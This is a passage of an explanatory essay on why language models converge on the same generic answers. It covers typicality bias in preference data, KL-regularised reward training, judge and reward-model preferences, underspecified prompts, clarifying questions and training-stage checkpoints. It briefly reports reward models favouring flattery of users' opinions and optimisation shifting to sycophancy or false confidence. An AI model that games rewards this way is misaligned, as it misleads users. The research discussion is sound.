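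When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high as for two equally typical answers, which would raise an even chance to about 59%. Analyzing all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly smaller values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

The effect is clear, but it doesn't by itself establish a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clear they are or how well they fit the request, and a clumsy or rambling answer is likely to be less probable and less helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated text gets worse at both ends of the probability range, and that raising the sampling temperature increases incoherence more than novelty. If improbable answers are often defective, raters who mark them down aren't necessarily favouring the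 familiar.

Some of the estimated typicality bias may also be a preference for length, because the regression on the matched pairs did not control for length. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict because they have more context before them, so longer answers tend to have a higher average probability per token. Raters often like longer answers for reasons other than predictability.

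The estimate and the derivation also use different quantities. The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, the total is 20 times the average. With β at 0.1, putting 0.57 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7 and raises the first joke's probability from 50% to 97%. If the reward depends on the average instead, the exponent is 1 + 0.57/(20 × 0.1), or about 1.3, and the probability rises to only 55%. The two calculations give the same result for a one-token answer such as "oak", but applying the estimate there assumes that it holds for raters comparing single words, when it came from raters comparing longer answers.

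Most other preference datasets have no separate rating for correctness. Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four such datasets and counted how often each of five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer was the more typical one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
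| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8–61.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above it, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points for 2,500 pairs. They also attribute the pattern to human annotators, although GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets. The comparisons don't control for quality, so part of the excess over 50% may arise because better answers are easier to predict. Even at face value, the rates show only a mild preference for typical answers, since raters chose the less typical one in about four comparisons out of ten.

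Even a mild preference for the familiar can matter if raters share it, because, unlike individual raters' random errors, it does not average out as a dataset grows. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model could estimate people's preferences perfectly and still preserve the full bias.

### Concentration without a bias

The usual training objective can also concentrate on one answer when judges have no preference for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach this conclusion by comparing two answers under the ideal result. (The "KL" in the title is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the technical name for the drift penalty.) The shared constant cancels, which leaves

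ln(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

The ratio between two answers' probabilities thus grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

Such gaps can arise even if nobody is biased. If 55% of raters find the mugging joke funnier than an equally common pun, the reward model scores it 0.2 higher, and with β at 0.1 the assistant tells it over the pun 88% of the time. The same 0.2 difference would have the same effect if it came from a quirk of the reward model rather than from anyone's taste.

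If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the starting model, whatever β is. A rare answer doesn't gain on a common one just by being equally good. With equal rewards, the three coffee jokes would stay at 50, 30 and 20%, so something other than the objective would have to cause a collapse toward the most common joke.

A weak penalty doesn't always favour the common answer, either. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common answer earns a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer earns 1. The common answer ends up more likely if the penalty strength, β, is above about 0.13, and the rarer one does if β is below that. The stronger the penalty, the more extra reward a rare answer needs to overtake a common one.

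Actual training can narrow a model's answers more than the ideal solution would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Under the formula, the two answers should keep their original ratio, so it cannot fully explain a collapse to 2 or a complete collapse to 1.

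*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the drift penalty counteracts. A simple case suggests how this works. Suppose 1 and 2 are both correct, and a model answers 1 in 60% of attempts, 2 in 20%, and something wrong in the rest. Training raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the score of 1 rises three times as fast as the score of 2. By the time the wrong answers have disappeared, 1 has a bigger lead than it started with. A strong penalty would gradually restore the original three-to-one ratio, but a weak one may not do so before training ends.

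The effect was much smaller for open-ended requests. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from WildChat, with a reward model scoring the answers. Two standard training methods raised the average reward from 10.9 to between 14.8 and 15.6. The average number of distinct answers changed little, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, with margins of error of about 0.25. The answers' embeddings became slightly more similar, but variety in short runs of words increased. The starting model was already a chat model, so earlier training may have removed much of its variety. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that ordinary reward training always causes a collapse in variety on realistic requests.

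The strength of the penalty also matters for the typicality account. At moderate penalties, the bias that Zhang and colleagues measured seems too small to make answers of more than a few words collapse. At very weak penalties, almost any difference in reward is enough, so a typicality bias isn't needed to explain why a model has one favourite answer. It may still help explain why models from different developers have the same favourite, since other quirks in their reward models should lead them to different answers unless those quirks are also shared.

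### Reward models and model judges

The reward models and language models that score answers during training may have preferences that people don't share. To test this, Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and to compare ten pairs of answers per request. They collected 25 judgments of each answer and each pair, 31,250 in total. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

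Jiang and colleagues compared the human averages with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. The correlations dropped substantially when they looked only at answers that people had rated about equally, or only at those where raters disagreed most. They conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people find comparably good, and that a model trained on those scores will overvalue one of the answers. The amplification described above would make these arbitrary differences harmful.

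But some of the drop in correlation would occur with any scorer. When answers have similar true average ratings, most of the difference between their measured averages can be noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.2. Among answers whose true averages also vary by only about 0.2, even a perfect scorer's correlation with the human averages would be just 0.7. The noise is greater where raters disagree more. A more direct test of the claim would compare how widely the reward models' scores vary among answers that people rated equally. The correlations also don't show whether the overvalued answer is usually the familiar one.

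*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined how language models judge answers from their own family, meaning models from the same line of development. Same-family answers were more predictable to the judges, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other answers. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25% per token. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated favouritism towards the family by 61%. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the favouritism, because a common cause could make related text both easier to predict and more highly rated, and a judge may be responding to real merits in the text.

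Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages. Their preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs within the most predictable quarter of the texts, where the favouritism should have vanished if familiarity explained all of it. It remained considerable on a programming benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no self-preference), but was negligible on a health benchmark, at 1.03.

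*Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed judges through the stages of their own training and found that their writing became more predictable while their preference for predictable writing barely changed. Post-training can therefore make a model's writing more conventional without changing its judgments to the same degree. This counts against a simple loop in which each generation of judges favors predictable text more strongly than the last, although a stable preference for such text could still narrow the range of what each new model writes when judges help to train it.

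Judges' preferences for particular features of style are better documented than a general preference for the familiar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes five such preferences in reward models and similar systems. These systems tend to favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, bullet points where prose would suit the request better, needless technical vocabulary, and agreement with the user's opinions. They also tend to favour vague, broad statements over specific ones.

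*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve model judges with human raters in several languages and found that, overall, ten of the twelve chose the longer answer more often than people did. The number was eleven in English but only five in Yoruba. People also tend to slightly prefer longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preference optimisation greatly amplifies this preference. Some methods that weaken the link between length and reward also make reward models less accurate and more than double their failures on requests where people do want the longer answer. The paper argues that correcting for length can shift the optimisation pressure to related features, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident.

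These preferences could produce the generic report on the coffee company. "Customer retention will remain an important area of focus" makes the report longer, sounds confident and cannot be wrong. A judge who compares two reports without checking the table has no reason to mark that sentence down, and might prefer it to a specific claim about revenue per subscriber. None of these studies tested reports on data, so this is an inference from their separate findings.

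Judges' preference for long answers also does not fit well with a typicality bias that applies to the probability of the whole answer. Each extra token lowers that probability, so such a bias would favour short answers. This is another reason to measure familiarity per token, which implies that the bias has smaller effects.

Even judges without these preferences would have no way to reward variety, because they see only two answers to one request. If they choose a joke, they don't find out that the model has given the same joke to thousands of other people.

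### Convergence before preference training

Parikh's tests of base models showed that models share many favourites before any judge has compared their answers, which is a problem for this whole line of explanation. Zhang and colleagues' account is consistent with this finding, because their formula needs a starting model that already has favourites to sharpen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, while others lose more during DPO. The first group is harder for Zhang and colleagues to explain, because preference data is used only after supervised fine-tuning, so typicality bias in that data cannot have caused most of the loss.

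One reply is that the examples used in fine-tuning also reflect someone's judgment. A person who writes an example answer tries to write what a good assistant would say, and developers discard answers they consider poor. If another assistant wrote the examples, the judges who shaped that assistant also influenced the examples. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the stories about Elias and the lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Someone had to generate or collect those stories and decide they were worth imitating.

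The reply is plausible, but this kind of selection may have only a weak effect. Suppose developers repeatedly draw two coffee jokes from the starting model and keep the better one as an example. If their judges choose the more typical joke 60% of the time, roughly the rate in the preference datasets, the mugging joke makes up 55% of the examples instead of 50%. A model that matched the examples exactly would tell it 55% of the time. After five rounds, each starting from the previous model, that share would reach about 74%. Choosing the best of many candidates, or having one assistant write all the examples, could narrow the range of jokes much faster.

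Extending the view to fine-tuning also makes it less precise, because the exponent in Zhang and colleagues' formula no longer applies. The people choosing the examples may have cared about accuracy or politeness and ended up with similar answers by accident. Comparing the base-model probabilities of accepted and rejected examples of equal quality would help to show whether they favored familiar text.

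The word "serendipity" suggests that judges can share a taste for something that isn't typical. The OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts, which suggests a probability below about 1.5%. Raising every probability to the same power cannot make such a rare word the most common one. Some later step must have raised its probability specifically, perhaps because the people or models that wrote and judged the answers favoured it as a particularly nice word.

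## The view that the request leaves out what a good answer is

A generic answer can also be a sensible reply to a request that leaves too much out. On this view, much of the remedy is up to the person who writes the request. In the explanations so far, a generic answer is instead a flaw that comes from the training text or the judges.

The person making a request usually knows whom the answer is for and what it has to achieve, and easily forgets that the model doesn't. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. People leave things out even when they start with all the details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which hired participants were asked to reproduce complete instructions through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time.

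### A generic answer for three possible readers

Someone who asks how a heat pump works could be a homeowner thinking of buying one, an apprentice installer or a pupil with a physics exam, and the question doesn't show which. Suppose an answer written for one of them scores 9 out of 10 with that reader and 2 with each of the others, while a generic answer scores 6 with everyone. If the three readers are equally likely, the tailored answer averages (9 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 4.3, so the generic one is the better choice.

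The generic answer remains the better choice until the model is fairly likely to guess the reader correctly. If p is the probability of a correct guess, a tailored answer averages 9p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds the generic answer's 6 only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. A hint that rules out the installer raises p to 50% and the average to 5.5, which is still below 6. A user who adds one detail and gets the same bland reply may think the model ignored it, when the detail didn't narrow down the reader enough to change the best answer. When p reaches 100%, a tailored answer scores 9 and the generic answer still scores 6.

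With the same numbers, preference training could favour bland answers even without any bias towards the familiar. If the homeowner, the installer and the pupil each compare the homeowner's version with the generic one, the generic one gets two of the three votes. If the two answers start out equally likely, preference optimisation with a drift penalty of 0.1 then makes the generic one about 1,000 times as likely as the other.

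This view resembles the argument about averaging over possible contexts, in which a model produces a generic sentence because it fits more kinds of text. In this view, the model produces one because it is useful to more readers, so the argument would hold even for a model trained only on excellent, specific writing.

Developers sometimes recommend generic text. For slides and promotional copy, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests telling the model to write "a useful generic draft" with placeholders or labelled assumptions if it has little or no support for its claims. The alternative would be to invent details. The model lacks facts in that case, and in the heat-pump example it doesn't know who the reader is. In both, a specific answer could easily be wrong.

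### The coffee report under stated criteria

The person with the coffee company's table asked only for "something about these numbers". Suppose she had written this instead:

"This is for our finance director, who knows the business. She has to decide whether to keep the price rise from £30 to £32 a quarter, which began in Q4. Compare Q4 with what we would have earned at the old price. The report works if, after reading it, she can decide and knows what evidence would change her mind."

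The left column below contains the original sentences, and the right column contains an invented report that meets the new request.

| Default report | Report under the stated criteria |
|---|---|
| Revenue grew steadily over the year, from £660,000 in the first quarter to £752,000 in the fourth. | Keep the price rise for now. Fourth-quarter revenue was £752,000, and the same subscribers would have brought in £705,000 at the old price. |
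| New subscribers fell from 3,000 to 1,800, while cancellations rose from 1,000 to 2,100. | Cancellations rose by 400 and new subscribers fell by 400, exactly as in the third quarter, so there is no clear sign that the higher price drove people away. |
| The company ended the year with 23,500 subscribers. | To earn as much at £30, we would have needed about 25,070 subscribers, or 1,570 more than we had. |
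| Overall, these results reflect a resilient business in a competitive market. | (Cut) |
| Customer retention will remain an important area of focus. | If both trends continue, we will lose a net 1,100 subscribers next quarter, and revenue will fall to about £717,000 even at the new price. |
| With continued investment in the customer experience, the company is well placed for sustainable growth. | Ask the 2,100 people who cancelled why they left. If more than about 1,570 of them left because of the price, reverse the rise. |

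Every sentence in the new report depends on the figures. The recommendation comes first, and revenue per subscriber matters more than total growth, because of the decision the director has to make. The £705,000 and the 25,070 come from the comparison. The last sentence comes from the test of success, since the director needs to know what would change her mind. The report can leave out the general remark about the market because she knows the business.

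Another reader would need different sentences. A warehouse manager ordering next quarter's beans, for example, needs the forecast of 22,400 subscribers and has little use for the price.

The new request also includes a fact that the table only suggests, that the company raised its price in the fourth quarter. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better information about the company rather than from clearer criteria. The example shows an answer that such a request makes possible, but a model could still get the arithmetic wrong or add the sentence about resilience.

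### What happens when a prompt leaves requirements out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20. They used automated checks to measure how often the answers met each requirement, stated or not.

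Models met unstated requirements less often than stated ones, with accuracy 22.6% lower on average. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did so in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but in only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This is roughly what the missing-information view predicts, since nearly everyone wants a clear format but only some people need the warning.

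Another result fits the view less well. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim. Users' needs presumably did not change that much in three months, so at least some defaults come from how developers trained a particular version rather than from a lack of information in the request.

Adding every requirement to the prompt also has limits, because models meet a smaller share of them as the list grows. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller open model. A program that chose which requirements to state improved accuracy by 3.8% while shortening the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements the models met without being told. These models date from 2024, and newer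 ones may handle long lists better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following longer instructions.

Realistic professional tasks give similar results. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations write requests based on their own work, with full context and reference files. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. In another test, the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its work for errors, inspect the layout and avoid wordiness. This raised the model's win rate in experts' comparisons by 5 percentage points and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

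That prompt made the work more careful, but it was the same for every task, so it gave the model no information about the reader. Full context did not guarantee success either. Experts who preferred a human's work to that of Claude, Gemini or Grok most often did so because the model had failed to follow the instructions.

Developers' guidance puts success criteria near the start of the process. The template in OpenAI's guide has a section for them, "what must be true before the final answer". One of the guide's sample instructions specifies a senior business audience, fewer than 400 words and the conclusion first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model to consider who will read a draft and to supply background that this reader lacks. A request for "something original" doesn't tell the model what the reader needs.

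Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. Its example of a bad criterion is that a model should classify the sentiment of posts "well". The better version sets a minimum accuracy score on 10,000 Twitter posts the model has not seen. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* assumes developers have defined such criteria before they start improving a prompt. These criteria are for testing a product across thousands of outputs, and someone who wants a single report needs something simpler, such as the finance director's test.

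### How often models ask, and what users gain

When a model lacks important information, it can reply with a clarifying question. In the heat-pump example, finding out who the reader is raises the score from 6 to 9, so a question is worthwhile unless the inconvenience to the user outweighs the 3-point gain.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues built a test called VagueBench to measure how often models reply with a clarifying question. They took real requests that contained everything needed and removed information from them. One request was to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. They removed only the instruction to summarise in one version, and the other details too in a vaguer version, which left "Help me work on this article".

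The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the request lacked only its purpose, no model asked a question more than 9% of the time. When it also lacked the details, the highest rate was 11%, and most models stayed below 4%.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions made it ask more often, but not very selectively. With such an instruction, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to about 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, but also in response to about 43% of the complete ones. Training worked better. It rewarded each question for the new information it obtained and for the quality of the answers that later followed from it. The trained model asked questions in response to about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones.

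To measure the benefit, Zhang, Bao and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how well the final answer covered what the original request contained, with a deduction for unsupported assumptions. Training raised the score on the vaguest requests from 0.38 to 0.67. It also raised the score on complete requests from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the model seldom asked questions about those. Part of the gain therefore came from better answers rather than from asking.

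The instruction to ask questions raised the score on the vaguest requests from 0.38 to 0.50 and left the score on complete requests almost unchanged, at 0.59. The user in these tests was a cooperative program that answered every relevant question, so the researchers expect real users to gain less.

Asking the user questions also helps models write long reports. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) shortened 100 detailed research requests by 10 to 90% and kept a finished report for each as the target. Seven models wrote reports with and without the chance to ask questions at up to five points in their work. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from the target report. Asking questions raised the average similarity to the target by 6.39 points on a 100-point scale. The gain was 3.4 points for GPT-5.1, which scored highest without questions, and 11 for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored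 lowest.

Individual reports improved in 74.4% of cases and got worse in 19.9%. The design partly explains the gains, because the answers came from the same report that the researchers used for scoring. The results still show that models can use the information they obtain, but not how much better a real reader would find the reports.

Two other studies of research agents support the same conclusion. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found a positive correlation between the quality of an agent's questions and the quality of its report, although better agents may simply be better at both. *IntentRL* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because training a model to ask about the user's intent improved the reports that followed.

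In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, results often levelled off or got worse as models asked more questions. Some of the answers to the extra questions were irrelevant or unusable. A model trained to ask only questions that mattered and that the user could answer performed about as well as GPT-5, while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

### What missing information does not explain

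The missing-information view explains why a single answer to a vague request might be bland, but not why so many models give the same one. In the heat-pump example, the generic answer scores higher than the alternatives. But when the request is to name a tree, oak, maple and willow would satisfy every user equally well, so a model that chose the most useful answer would have no reason to prefer oak.

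A defender of this view could be right that oak is slightly safer because more people know it, but that small advantage doesn't explain why nearly every answer is oak. A strong optimiser such as preference training is a more likely cause than the wording of the request. It is even harder to defend "serendipity" as the safe choice when someone asks for any word.

Even when a generic answer is best, there are usually many possible ones. An explanation of heat pumps for a general audience could start with a fridge, a radiator or a diagram. The argument for generic answers doesn't favor any of these, so it gives no reason for different models to choose the same one.

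The argument also fails when the user asks for several answers. Three versions of the heat-pump explanation, one for each reader, would give everyone a 9, while three generic versions would still give everyone a 6. A model that lacked information should therefore vary its answers. Yet in the study of teaching materials, asking for 20 varied responses in one request changed the models' wording more than the tasks they set.

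That study raises another difficulty for this view, because its requests were detailed and the models still relied on the most common kinds of task far more than people did. More detail might have helped, since no request is ever complete. But if a defender can always point to a missing detail, no result could count against the view. A fair test would set the success criteria in advance and check whether models that meet them still give the same answer when other answers would meet them equally well.

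Another problem is that models rarely ask clarifying questions. This may be because they don't notice what is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions, some of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each of three films. When ten models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the same questions, the share of direct answers was usually over 95%, and no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases.

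The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones, even if it can't tell them from clear ones. The models were also old, with none newer than GPT-4.1.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom asked for clarification when a partner's wording was ambiguous, and that the ambiguity mostly seemed to be a deliberate way of keeping the conversation short. When they did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing.

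Guessing first can be better than either asking or giving a generic answer. Suppose the model picks one of the three heat-pump readers, states its assumption and lets the user correct it. Suppose also that each extra exchange lowers the score by 1.5 points. Asking first scores 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. Guessing first scores 9 a third of the time and 7.5 otherwise, for an average of 8. The generic answer scores 6, or 7.5 if the user then says which reader they are. The case for the generic answer therefore depends on the conversation ending after one reply.

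Much post-training makes that assumption. If a judge scores a single reply, a question looks like a failure to answer, and a tailored guess averages only 4.3. The generic answer then scores highest, even though it would be the worst of the three in a real conversation. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to this single-reply training, and Su and Cardie similarly argue that current rewards encourage models to hide their doubts. Neither group tested its explanation by changing only the length of the conversations that judges see.

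Some researchers have begun to train models on what happens after the model asks a clarifying question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work that simulated users who meant different things by the same request. That work used what the simulated users said later in the conversation to decide which question a model should learn to ask.

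According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification where they would have made assumptions. OpenAI doesn't say how often Astra asks, so it is hard to compare it with the models in VagueBench. The company also offers developers prompts that make the model ask less, because it can stop to ask when users expect it to carry on. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue.

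## Which stage of training produces the convergence

Most developers release only the finished assistant. A few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can send the same requests to every checkpoint and see at which stage the answers become more alike.

The explanations predict that convergence appears at different stages of training. If it comes from web text, a base model should already favour the answers that assistants later give, at least when the preceding text makes clear that a helpful reply comes next. Post-training would do little more than make the model always respond as if it were in that context. If convergence comes from judges rewarding familiar answers, most of the narrowing should happen during preference optimisation, when judges' choices enter the training directly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities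 and Alignment* (2025) argues that this stage vastly over-represents majority preferences. A model could then use one of two synonyms nearly every time, even though people hardly care which it uses.

The missing-information view is less specific about timing. On this view, safe, general replies should appear once training rewards usefulness, which could be during supervised fine-tuning or later. A simpler possibility is that the example answers in supervised fine-tuning are too alike. In that case, the model's answers should become less varied during that stage, and how much should depend on who or what wrote the examples.

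### Early comparisons of base models and assistants

Parikh credits Janus with the earliest account of the problem, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2022. "Mode collapse" has since become the usual name for a model's concentration on a few outputs.

In later controlled comparisons, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. West and Potts (2025) reported that base models beat assistants at picking random numbers and at games in which a predictable player loses. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found less conceptual variety after post-training, in a study that included the colours models associate with words.

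Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which training stage reduced the diversity of its outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite earlier studies that attributed the loss of diversity to DPO for stories, the reward stage for creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning problems. These studies also used different models and data, so their findings don't necessarily contradict one another.

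Some of the variety in base models' output also comes from failed answers, such as responding to a request for a job with an anecdote about a film actress. This kind of variety isn't worth recovering. Fortier and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and colleagues in which models trained on preferences could outperform base models when judged on both quality and variety.

### Measurements after each stage

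Fortier and colleagues tested two model families with published checkpoints, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which adds openly documented post-training to the Llama 3.1 base model. They collected 50 replies from every checkpoint to each of the 100 hand-checked requests from Infinity-Chat. The table gives the average embedding similarity between replies to the same request. The last training stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

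| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that the convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning, before training uses any preference data. The later stages also barely changed which requests had the most uniform replies, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

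The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for OLMo than for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, the median similarity of replies that express different ideas, was 0.70 to 0.72. Tülu's averages after supervised fine-tuning are barely above that range, and DPO then adds almost 0.1. By this measure, DPO seems to produce most of Tülu's excess similarity, though the baseline is only a rough guide because it comes from other models' replies. The comparison leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer such requests, so it can't show how much supervised fine-tuning changed similarity.

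Parikh's census does include base models. He sent each of its 96 one-word requests 20 times to the checkpoints of three training pipelines. The percentages in the table below are the share of answers that match the census favourite. The numbers in brackets are the effective number of answers, calculated from his average entropies.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
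|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% (9.1) | 54% (2.5) | 58% (2.2) | 57% (2.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% (8.2) | 37% (3.7) | 43% (2.8) | 42% (2.7) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% (15.1) | 22% (7.6) | 19% (7.4) | 18% (8.0) |

Supervised fine-tuning makes the largest difference in all three models. Parikh had only the base and final versions of a fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and the share rose from 15% to 40% between them.

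The two studies' results differ on how DPO affected Tülu. The similarity of its long replies rose sharply, while its one-word answers moved slightly away from the favourites. DPO may have made the long replies more alike in length, layout and phrasing, all of which affect embeddings. The overlap in wording that Fortier and colleagues measured also rose at the DPO stage. But the ideas in the long replies may have converged too, which a test with one-word answers would miss.

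Part of the jump from base to supervised fine-tuned models in Parikh's table comes from the model learning to answer at all. His ranking test avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities of about six common answers per category. In the base models, the census favourite came first in 56 to 68% of categories, and this share did not rise with supervised fine-tuning. For the largest OLMo model, it was 68% before and after.

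In that model, though, the favourite's share of the six answers' combined probability rose 14 points, from 44% to 58%, compared with a rise of 31 points in the sampled answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the 31-point rise came from the model giving a recognisable answer more often, and the rest from a stronger preference for the favourite.

### Favourites in base models

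If a base model already tends to give certain answers, the right prompt might elicit them without further training. Fortier and colleagues tested this on three base models with seven or eight billion parameters. The simplest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to continue. Another version put three well-known metaphors before it, and a third began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might.

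With the plain opening, the metaphors for time varied and included a rubber band and a worm. After the assistant's greeting, Llama's base model used a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo's and Qwen's used a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often used a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, though less consistently. For nostalgia, each model had a different favorite among a time machine, a blanket and a ghost, so the greeting made each model more repetitive without always leading them to the same metaphor.

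This fits the averaging argument well, because an opening that identifies the speaker rules out most of the contexts the text could have come from. The three-example version shows how much the choice of context matters. When the examples were common metaphors, such as a rollercoaster or a storm, Llama compared time to a river in 82% of its answers. With less common ones, such as a library or a kettle, it did so in only 27%, and no other image appeared in more than 16%.

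Post-training doesn't always keep the base model's top answer either. After the greeting, the top answers from Llama's base model were a time machine for nostalgia and a bridge for language, but a small amount of fine-tuning changed them to a photograph and a map. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several sets of associations, and that different prompts or training examples bring out different ones.

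Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, give a similar account of random choices. They used 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, and started the model's reply with 100 different phrases, from "drum roll" to "According to my calculations, the number is". In the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 base models, the most likely number changed with the phrase. For example, the most likely digit was 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrase hardly affected the distribution of answers, which closely resembled one that the base model had produced after some phrase. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the options that were already likely.

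Their evidence that fine-tuning selects an existing distribution is weaker than it looks, because they searched 100 candidates for the one closest to the model's answers after fine-tuning. They also found a good match for Tülu in the base model of the other family, OLMo, but chose it the same way. A prediction would need to name the distribution in advance. For one-word metaphors about time, the closest task to the ones in this debate, they couldn't recover a matching distribution from any of the 100 openings. The evidence for the collapse doesn't depend on the search, because the answers clearly stopped varying with the opening.

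Another difficulty is that recent base models were trained on a lot of text written by assistants. OLMo 3's later pretraining includes questions with model-written answers, and ordinary web pages now contain chatbot text. Fortier and colleagues note that Qwen's base model needed less prompting to converge than the others, possibly because its training text contained more such material. The answers a base model favours may therefore come partly from the post-training of older assistants. A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would be a better test of the web-text view.

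### How far a few examples can move a favourite

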